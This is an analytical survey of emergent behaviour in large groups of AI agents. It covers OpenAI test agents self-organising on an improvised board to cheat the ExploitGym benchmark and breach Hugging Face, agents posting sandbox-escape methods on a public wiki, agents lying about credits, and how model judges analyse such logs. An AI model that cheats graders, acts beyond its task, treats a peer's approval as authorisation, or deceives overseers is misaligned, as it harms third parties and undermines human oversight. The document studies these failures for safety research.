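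Some evidence on agents that write their own penalties comes from a different setting. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave five agents a shared resource to harvest and let them make and enforce rules. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was abundant, but gave no advantage when there was too little to support everyone.

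Paglieri and colleagues also argue for communication channels that people and agents can audit. The library and messages that spread the cheat also let honest agents discover it, whereas OpenAI's test agents coordinated through hidden channels with little internal dissent. The Next Web infers that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. This is true for prover-theta, which found the flaw itself, but less plausible for agents that learned the method from the library. It might be better to let agents read and question one another's proofs but hold back new proofs until they have had a second check. A person or program would still have to act on complaints quickly, since an organiser who read them once an hour could have missed the entire 27 minutes.

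## OpenAI's test agents: an unplanned organisation of about 1,200

OpenAI meant each of its test agents to work alone, so it gave them no message board or library, unlike DeepMind, which gave its hundred mathematics agents both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents made their own message board, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. Some became managers and gave orders to others, and the agents worked out rules for sharing equipment. Their collaboration led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which about 700 of them took part.

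The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each required an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and return a code as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

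OpenAI later let three outsiders study the case on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which they relied largely on other agents to read. The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, so the investigators could often see why an agent adopted a habit.

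### A request for help

One agent named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the specified weakness could not lead to the code, and it had noticed other agents using the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas. One of the agents that posted there reasoned, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after PHASEONE10841's message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

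The founder did not realise that it had prompted the messages it saw, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. This was plausible, because other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier without its knowledge. Agents had also left one another notes during training in May, including one asking whether anybody had a missing file. OpenAI erased the earlier messages in July while repairing the service, but it had trained the research model while agents were exchanging them, so the habit may have survived in the model.

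The founder's first message was a string of abbreviations that would have meant little to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand such messages immediately, perhaps because the writer and reader ran on the same model and had similar tasks.

### The check that nobody was making

Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and others posted whatever they had found. Within hours, agents could get the correct code for any task from the board, and an agent that submitted the code for its own task would have passed.

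Many kept working for days instead. They had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents had tried to outwit a grader that did not exist and had not improved their scores.

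This was a false-belief cascade. The founder passed the belief to its successor in its notes, and much of the board's later work depended on it. The agents could not easily discover the mistake because each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not report the result.

The agents were better at correcting beliefs they could test. When some agents' computers restarted unexpectedly, agents on the board first blamed a shortage of memory. Others then reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that the prediction had been wrong.

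### A coordinator with a larger budget

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of findings so the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer reasoned that it should "not own everything" and began handing out work.

One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up around 20% of all assignments on 9 July and around 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. No one had elected it, and it had no obvious way to punish an agent that ignored it. Its authority probably came from having the notes and the time to follow many projects, and from dealing with agents that were ready to accept a task.

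Agents often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. One project had a series of owners, and the coordinator told them to recruit agents near the end of their budgets. When one recruit looked promising, a dozen or more agents offered it files or advice.

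Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But in the days they studied, the group did not find a general way to satisfy the imagined grader. The researchers also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts".

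Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended them. They included the main coordinators of the breach, and activity fell sharply. It's hard to say whether the organisation could have replaced its managers, because it lost many of its workers too.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents needed rules because they shared equipment. They used HOLD to tell others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an action. A shared item could also have an "owner", the only agent supposed to change it.

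In one case, a file that a whole team needed disappeared, and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar absence, then announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another continued to respect a hold but noted that many of its colleagues were violating it. An agent also complained that a colleague's processes were blocking its team's queue and that the colleague had "ignored our pause requests".

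Personal mailboxes show how a convention spread. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Five hours after that, another agent left a message in the second mailbox. Later, an agent looked at a colleague's mailbox, decided to adopt the new convention, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

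This is better evidence of social learning than the similar-looking posts on Moltbook, because the transcript shows the agent looking at the mailbox and then deciding to copy it. However, the two earlier inventions show that copies of one model can arrive at the same habit without learning it from one another.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under a colleague's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. One recipient acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

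A signature also doesn't show whether the order is sensible. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, draws on research into how people organise during disasters and argues that good coordination, accurate beliefs and authorised action can each occur without the others. The agents on the board coordinated fairly well, but their central belief was wrong and their work was well outside the assigned task.

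### Giving up a run for the "collective"

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter told it that its own chance was already gone and that the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

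Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing, and that giving up its run would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *g* each. The expected number of passes rises if

*ng* > *p*

If 200 agents each become one percentage point more likely to pass, the group gains two passes on average. A single agent's own chance is worth at most one pass, so an agent that values its colleagues' success as much as its own should always agree. A recruiter then only needs to persuade it that *n* is large, and saying "hundreds" would be enough.

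Many volunteers also thought *p* was close to zero when it was close to one. OpenAI's grader required only the correct code, but these agents had seen the code and expected to be disqualified for it, so they called themselves "poisoned". They risked runs that could have passed to learn about a check that did not exist. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational.

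Other agents were more cautious. The agent that had proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own experiment shortly before submitting it, because the benefit seemed too small for the risk. After a volunteer tried a different test and never came back, its colleagues told everyone not to repeat it.

Only a minority of the agents seem to have acted out of altruism. Wijk and colleagues had a model judge label the motives of 100 agents that joined the breach in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as directly assigned, and 21 as wanting to help peers or strengthen the group. The researchers did not check these labels closely. The overlap between the first two motives may explain why the published accounts differ. *Deviant Machines* (2026) treats the motive as contested because Hugging Face thought the agents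 were looking for solutions, while the METR and Redwood investigators emphasised the grader.

Some agents lost sight of their own tasks. OpenAI reports that they began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group, whether or not it helped them. One agent described the change as "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is goal drift, similar to what happened in the AI Village when Claude Opus 4.8 went from helping every agent to publishing poems for one of them.

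### Refusals and the missing report to a human

Some agents read the board and left. One reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But 533 agents were already established on the board when the breach began, and more than 90% of them took part. Many recognised that the breach was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

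An agent could also treat another agent's approval as authorisation. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first reasoned that "GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more authority than the first. Ash, in *Agents of Chaos*, similarly accepted demands from visitors who had no authority to make them.

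Objections sometimes worked. One agent proposed sending a stranger a polite email to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The email was a fairly mild act, and few agents objected to the far more serious ones around them.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, less than half of one percent, and none of them did so. One concluded that there was no user to notify. Another decided that reporting was not its task, and some took their concerns to the board as if it were in charge.

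In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating objected to it. Those agents had a channel for complaints, and they were losing credit to the cheats. OpenAI's agents had no contact address for complaints, and there was no obvious victim among them. The missing channel can only be part of the explanation, because none of them looked for one, even though they were unusually good at finding ways to communicate.

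### What caused it

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete through the specified weakness, which they did not intend. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

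Impossible tasks were therefore probably a major cause, though part of this gap may arise because agents stop once they solve their task, while stuck agents keep going and have longer to find the board. Being stuck also didn't always lead an agent to join. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", and 30% had impossible tasks, then 6,000 were stuck and at most a fifth of them joined.

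*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested this cause on a smaller scale, in a group where half the agents could not finish their tasks. Those agents asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. One line in a configuration file, which listed a shared board, was enough to start them coordinating. Because the researchers had supplied the board, the experiment is better evidence that stuck agents will use a board than that they will build one.

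OpenAI found that the participation rate could rise with the amount of reasoning it allowed each agent. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board and lets it manage a project that lasts for days.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI's review found that cheating increased during the training runs for the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and received a reward. This helps explain why the agents looked for a way round ExploitGym, but not why they worked together, since an agent can cheat alone.

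OpenAI suspects that cooperation came from another part of training, in which models learn to delegate work through an official tool. Some models then began to cooperate where no tool was available. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction in which agents asked others for help much more often after researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agents had been trained to collaborate. The researchers call this evidence crude, which seems right because telling a model about its training is different from training it.

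The number of agents mattered too. If each of 6,000 stuck agents had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss this. Once a board exists, other agents only have to notice it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that finding the board does not explain how the agents first converged on it. Independent discovery, imitation and a habit learned in training could all have contributed, and the mailboxes show that independent discovery and imitation can occur together.

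The scaffold probably mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual prompt and scaffold. But the test measured break-ins, so agents with those protections might still form an organisation around something less harmful.

No experiment has varied all these causes at the original scale. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help, and training probably made it easy for them to cheat and cooperate. The large number of agents and their long budgets then allowed a rare idea to grow into an organisation. The combination had already occurred once in a milder form, though OpenAI describes it as rare and unexpected.

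### The wiki incident

From late May 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's began posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers who found the posts, quoted by Clark, say the agents had a web look-up task and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. The agents used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. The number of agents may be quite different from the number of names, since one agent could use several.

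About 13,000 of the edits came in a single week in June, according to Willison's timeline. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents noticed and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The agents stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after a report by the news agency.

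Agents can organise during a task as ordinary as a look-up, without being assigned to hack anything. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) also cites a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents left one another instructions in a code repository. In OpenAI's cases, such communication usually began when an agent left a note for itself in a shared place and another agent found it, so agents can start communicating by accident.

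### What the AI Village had and had not seen

After OpenAI published its account, the AI Village team argued that people could have predicted much of what happened from its own experiment. The team listed earlier examples under fourteen headings. Village agents had already appointed themselves leaders, formed teams around goals of their own, divided up work, damaged one another's projects and accepted instructions without a clear reason. Some had cheated at games, and others had refused to go along with another agent's plan.

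The team names two important exceptions. It had not seen agents leave their assigned goals to gather resources for the group, though it thinks its data might contain examples. It also had not seen agents turn to desperate methods when a task was impossible. When the organisers asked agents to reduce global poverty and global suffering, none overstepped its bounds. The organisers suggest this is because nobody rewards Village agents for success, and the agents probably know it.

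That explanation is plausible, but the tasks were also different. An agent cannot end poverty in two weeks, but it can always build another web page and count it as progress, whereas an ExploitGym agent either has the code or does not. The Village team also says that despair did push one agent into misbehaviour: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to find even ordinary tasks impossible. This makes the second exception less clear-cut.

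One of the claimed matches looks wrong. The team says that OpenAI's agents avoided contacting humans because they worried about social engineering, and compares this with GPT-5.6 Luna's self-imposed rules against bothering people. But that worry was about the email asking a stranger for data. The agents that considered raising an alarm gave other reasons for not contacting humans, such as having no one to tell.

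The team admits that it chose its examples with hindsight. The Village has so many hours of records that a search for almost any odd behaviour may succeed. If the records contained examples of four-fifths of all such behaviours, a list of fourteen would produce about eleven matches even if the Village were useless for forecasting. A fairer test would be for the team to write down, before the next incident, what it expects to happen and what it expects not to happen.

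Someone forecasting from the Village might also have seriously underestimated what 1,200 agents could achieve, because a lone Village agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. The 1,200 agents did get in one another's way, as a forecaster could have expected, but they also achieved things that one agent probably could not. The Village team says it cannot track whether its agents would cooperate covertly or by accident, because the Village gives them a chat room. Its records could suggest how agents would behave on a message board, but not that they would build one.

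OpenAI had more direct evidence of its own. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

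## How the logs are analysed and how far the readings can be trusted

Outsiders know what happened on the OpenAI agents' message board only through logs, and nobody has read those logs in full. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. Researchers therefore use language models to read most of the logs, so a published count of lies or refusals depends on how accurately the models read them.

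Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out the usual procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Researchers collect the records in one database, remove incomplete runs and read some transcripts by hand before they automate anything. They choose some of these transcripts at random and others for odd features, such as a success in suspiciously few steps. Then they build a scanner, which is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs. Some scanners search for fixed words. In one example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A language model used as a judge can catch more refusals, but it can also mislabel them, so researchers need to compare its labels with human ones.

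For an agent society, researchers also have to put all the agents' logs on one timeline and trace each claim from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it.

### Rebuilding the OpenAI record

Wijk and colleagues worked with a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 87% were fragments of some 5,900 files, and only about 63,000 were ordinary messages. Counting every entry as a message would overstate the amount of conversation about seventeen times.

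The choice of transcripts mattered more. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the break-in. This search over-represented agents that took part, and the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the researchers' last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because they contained the board's address. A transcript could contain the address whether the agent joined the break-in or refused, so the new set was much better for estimating what share joined.

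To check how complete the set of transcripts was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a probable author for six more. The researchers conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, the true share written by others could still be about 5%, so "well over" is slightly optimistic. The test also covers only this board, not the files that agents passed through outside services.

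The researchers also traced in the other direction, from important messages to the agents that read them and changed course as a result. Nobody can do this for Moltbook, because its public data do not show what an agent had read.

The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. Agents sometimes learned the time by accident, for instance by running a command that printed the date, and the researchers used these moments as fixed points. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and later *t*₂, with *n* steps in between, they estimated the time of step *k* as

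*t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *k*/*n*

Suppose an agent sees that the time is 10:00 and, sixty steps later, that it is 10:30. The formula puts step 20 at 10:10. But if one of the first twenty steps was a program that ran for twenty minutes, step 20 happened at about 10:23.

The researchers tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches of the log where times are easy to estimate. The estimates are good enough to show that one agent made a mailbox hours before another did, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they had it within a minute of each other.

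Most transcripts were also missing a short stretch, often because the agent's computer had restarted. Agents can alter records too, so analysts should work from a copy the agents could not access.

### Sixty-four cases in 109,000 summaries

After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, the AI Village team wrote in its article on the agents' emails to charities that it had not noticed any agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. The team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and, Tekofsky reports, found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. People who follow a project closely can evidently miss a rare behaviour.

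Sixty-four in 109,000 is about one in 1,700. The denominator is too large for measuring how often the agents said something false, because in many steps an agent only clicks a button or reads a page and tells nobody anything.

The numerator is also too small because it leaves out false claims made without a stated plan to deceive. In two weeks in autumn 2025, a few Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 emails, and most contained false claims of this kind. That is at least 150 emails, more than twice the number of cases in all 109,000 summaries.

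The review could count a falsehood only if the agent knew the statement was false and mentioned this in its reasoning, the summary kept the mention, and the search found it. The true number of deliberate falsehoods could be 64, if all of them met these conditions, or 640, if only a tenth did. The count can't include cases where agents repeated o3's claim about a contact list, because those agents believed it.

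Agents often fill in missing information without describing this as lying. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with broken tools or missing files. The agents frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then returned a confident answer that didn't mention the problem.

A search for stated intent can also count too many cases. In the vending competition, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it, so a judge that flagged every time the idea came up would have recorded about thirty offences. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a judge explicitly instructed to separate the options a model explores from the conclusion it reaches. The Village team avoided this error by counting a case only if the agent also carried out its plan.

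Intent is easier to measure in a controlled game. In the experiments for *When Agents Lie*, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents that broke their announcements had already planned to do so in private more than 90% of the time. Because every agent had to write a plan, a plan without deceit is at least some evidence of honesty, whereas the absence of deceit from a Village agent's reasoning is hardly any. However, asking for a private plan may encourage an agent to scheme.

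The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its function, as causing others to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. By this definition, the emails about Heifer International count as deception if they misled anyone to the agents' advantage, whatever the agents intended. Researchers would then need to know how many of an agent's statements were false, which requires something to check them against.

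### Eighty-one flags for deception

Emergence World had such a check because its software recorded every credit transfer. A model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns in batches of fifty and flagged 81 for deception. Akkil and colleagues then compared each flag with the credit ledger, votes and other records. In the Grok town, for example, an agent was telling its neighbours that it was dying and needed one credit when it had about fifteen.

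Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct. Some flags concerned boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger" that left nothing to check, so the researchers could not tell whether those flags were correct. The table's main precision figures leave them out, and the last column shows the lowest and highest possible precision if they were all wrong or all correct.

| Town | Flags | Verified | False | Undecidable | Precision, decided flags | Possible range |
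|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 63% | 43–75% |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 63% | 31–81% |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| All | 81 | 50 | 14 | 17 | 78% | 62–83% |

The perfect precision score in the Claude town is based on only 29 flags from about six episodes, because an agent that told the same story to five neighbours received five flags. Eleven of the flags came from two declared experiments, in which agents agreed to spread a false claim and watch how the town reacted. If these don't count as deception, precision falls to 62%.

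"Verified" means that a statement was false, not necessarily that it was a lie. Two seconds after a transfer failed, an agent in the mixed town announced that it had sent the credit. It may have lied, or it may not yet have processed the error. The dying agent's claim is stronger evidence of lying, because the agent kept making it for long enough to rule out an outdated balance in its prompt as the cause.

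Several of the false flags were against agents that were telling the truth. A Gemini agent complained that a neighbour had stolen five credits and set fire to a building. The judge called this a fabrication, although the records confirmed both. The judge was shown only fifty actions at a time, with at most 300 characters of detail for each, so it may not have seen the record of the theft. A company that used this judge as a monitor could have punished agents for reporting misconduct.

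The counts from the human part of the audit are also inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues attribute ten of the mixed town's twelve verified deceptions to Gemini agents, but they say three flags against Grok agents held up, which would make thirteen.

Recall is the share of all real deceptions that the judge caught:

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

Nobody checked the 70,408 actions that the judge did not flag for deception, so the number it missed is unknown. If one in a thousand of those actions was deceptive, the judge missed about 70 and its recall was 42%. If one in a hundred was, it missed about 700 and its recall was 7%. Checking by hand would take a lot of work, because even if a researcher read 3,000 random unflagged actions and found no deception, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand. An easier test would be to compare every message in which an agent claimed to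 have no credits with that agent's balance in the ledger. The share of false claims that the judge had flagged would be its recall for this one kind of lie.

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that nine batches failed to reach the judge, and that the software recorded up to 450 actions in them as innocent. They also note that the judge came from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town. The judge flagged every punch, theft and arson, but these involved a named tool. Lies may be harder to detect because they can be ordinary sentences.

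All this weakens the finding that the Claude town had the most verified deception. Its agents mostly lied about credits, which could be checked against the ledger, while half of the flags in the Gemini town were undecidable. Part of the difference between the towns may therefore come from how easy their lies were to check.

### An analyst that ran on one of the models involved

Wijk and colleagues had no ledger that could answer most of their questions, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The model calls cost about $400,000, roughly $300 per transcript, and were covered by credits from OpenAI. The agents searched the whole set of transcripts twelve times, including once for agents that helped their peers and once for agents that thought of alerting a human. In each search, the model listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read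 the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a report.

The reports came to well over a thousand pages. The researchers spot-checked what they could, but they had no time to read much of the analysis of joint projects or team structures, both important for judging whether the agents had formed an organisation.

The researchers caught some errors by the analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review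 the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The agents involved in the breach had made the same mistake when they treated a colleague's "GO" as authorisation.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the logs, also ran some of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some, and they worry that reading about collusion could have made the model more inclined to collude. A simpler worry is that it may have shared blind spots with the agents it was judging, as the shopkeeper Claudius and its manager did. Having another company's model reread a few dozen transcripts would be a useful check, if OpenAI allowed it.

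This matters more for some claims than for others. The search for agents that thought of alerting a human found between three and six. Even if it missed three out of every four, the true number would be at most 24, or less than 2% of the transcripts, so it is fairly safe to conclude that such agents were rare. Judgements about how skilfully the agents worked together are less secure, because they depend on anecdotes that the analysis agents chose and summarised.

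### How often judges and people agree

A common argument for using models as judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In a 2023 study that *POIROT* (2026) cites, strong models agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks, which was close to the rate between humans. *POIROT* adds that a judge needs expert knowledge of the system it is assessing. Raw agreement is also a poor measure for rare events. If one action in a hundred breaks a rule, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human rater 99% of the time.

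Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test, using transcripts of agents at work. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, they built model judges to find four kinds of flaw, such as a broken tool or an answer that the agent could simply look up, and compared the judges with human graders on 742 transcripts. The judges found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed, but they also missed some themselves. Their accuracy varied a lot with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the model. The graders could see the judges' output while they worked, which probably increased agreement between the two.

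Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check to rule out a common flaw. If a share *r* of transcripts contain it and the reader catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ

They assumed that humans catch 80% of violations and model judges catch 50%. Under those assumptions, a human has to read 75 transcripts, or a judge 120, without finding a violation to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence.

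This calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent, which is reasonable for separate test runs but not for an agent society. During the week of the contact list, every agent in the Village repeated one agent's mistake, so a researcher would have learned little about how often such mistakes begin by reading more of that week's transcripts.

Even trained people disagree about what went wrong. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience practised on shared examples and then labelled failures in groups of agents. Their agreement on the main type of failure was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

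κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.62 corresponds to about 73% raw agreement. All three annotators chose the same step as the earliest point where a repair was possible in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. A model judge is unlikely to match human labels better than the humans match one another.

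Published labels can hide this disagreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure, then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Discussion probably improved the labels, but readers can tell little from the final agreement about how hard the cases were.

Current tools are meant to make a reading easier to check. Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page, it can handle transcripts from several agents at once and test a scanner against human labels. Docent, from the research group Transluce, helps a researcher turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a judge can apply. It also records the queries and readings behind a result step by step, so someone else can follow them.

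*Transect* (2026) describes a tool that condenses the transcript of a very long run into an account with links to the original passages. The tool distinguishes what the software recorded, such as when an agent's memory was compressed, from what a model judged. Readers could apply the same distinction to the studies described here. The arsons in Emergence World are recorded events, while the motives attributed to the agents that joined the Hugging Face breach are a model's judgements.

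### Sorting failures into types

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known list of failures in groups of agents. They used more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven software frameworks to identify 14 types of failure, which fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents that misunderstand or work against one another, and failures to check the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises the taxonomy.

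The AI Village's contact list could go in any of these groups. The memory system had no reliable way to mark a placeholder as invented, the agents accepted a colleague's word, and nobody opened the file. To pick one main category, an annotator must decide which of these was the real cause, which helps explain why annotators disagree.

Models have even more trouble with finer distinctions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which models labelled whole debates between agents directly. They sometimes recognised a broad category, such as a failure to recover from an error, but had difficulty identifying which turn caused it or whether a later reply had repaired it. A researcher tracing a false belief through weeks of messages needs to establish both.

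MAST is also a classification of failed tasks. Agents in a town or a village may have no task that clearly fails, and behaviour that changes over a fortnight may not go wrong at any single step. A researcher studying drift would have to compare an agent's behaviour at several times instead of looking for a single error.

### Vivid episodes, missing controls and human words

The way researchers select material from the logs can change their findings, even when they have good reasons to write about memorable incidents such as the plea for help and the burned library. At the height of the Hugging Face breach, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned it, but among the messages that a model had rated very important, the figure was about 90%. Someone who read only those messages would have overestimated how much of the board's activity concerned the breach.

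Random samples help with this, but they can't show what would have happened under different conditions, for example whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have blamed its computer if it hadn't had its notes about bugs. Few of the studies have anything like a control. The exceptions include the Village's games contest without a shared chat and the shuffled votes in the Maryland study of Moltbook.

Akkil and colleagues could choose a representative run of each Emergence World town only after seeing the other runs. They now plan to have a model judge label the outcomes, and to check its labels against their own. This would show whether the judge agrees with them, but they would need independent annotators to find out whether the labels make sense to anyone else.

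Describing agents in human terms can also imply conclusions that the logs do not support. Tekofsky writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro "often despaired and gave up". The transcripts show that the agent called itself trapped and sometimes stopped trying, but they do not show whether it felt anything. The word "despaired" may also suggest the wrong remedy, since the most useful advice Gemini received was to test its computer.

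Emergence World also uses "crime" in a different sense from the ordinary one. Its count gives a punch the same weight as burning a library and excludes failed thefts. The model judge used a looser definition that included attempts and mentions of past offences. It recorded 1,018 violations of all kinds in the Gemini town, compared with 683 crimes by the stricter count.

The AI Village team was more careful with the word "lie" and chose not to use it for the false emails, because nobody could know the agents' true intent. But it said Opus 4.1 engaged in "doublethink", when the records show only that the agent's prompt contained two contradictory statements and that its emails matched the false one.

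## Which behaviours need a long run to appear

Running a town of agents for fifteen days or a village for nine months is worth the money only if it reveals faults that an afternoon's test would miss. Akkil and colleagues argue that the most important dynamics, such as drift and agents' influence on one another, emerge only over time. The case studies support this for some behaviours and contradict it for others.

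### The earliest recorded onsets

| Behaviour | Case | Earliest onset | Unit | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims | AI Village, charity and puzzle emails | after 5–10 emails | actions | memory |
| Cheating | DeepMind's mathematics agents | about 57 minutes | running time | incentives |
| Violence | Emergence World, Grok town | within hours; town extinct in about 4 days | real time | incentives |
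| Conversation loop | Project Vend | one night | calendar time | number of agents |
| False claim reaching another agent | Northeastern's OpenClaw agents | about 1 day after the post | calendar time | number of agents |
| Unplanned organisation | OpenAI's test agents | under 2 days | calendar time | number of agents, incentives |
| Theft by a peaceful agent | Emergence World, mixed town | day 10 | real time | incentives |
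| Price agreement | Vending-Bench Arena | within 1 year | simulated time | incentives |
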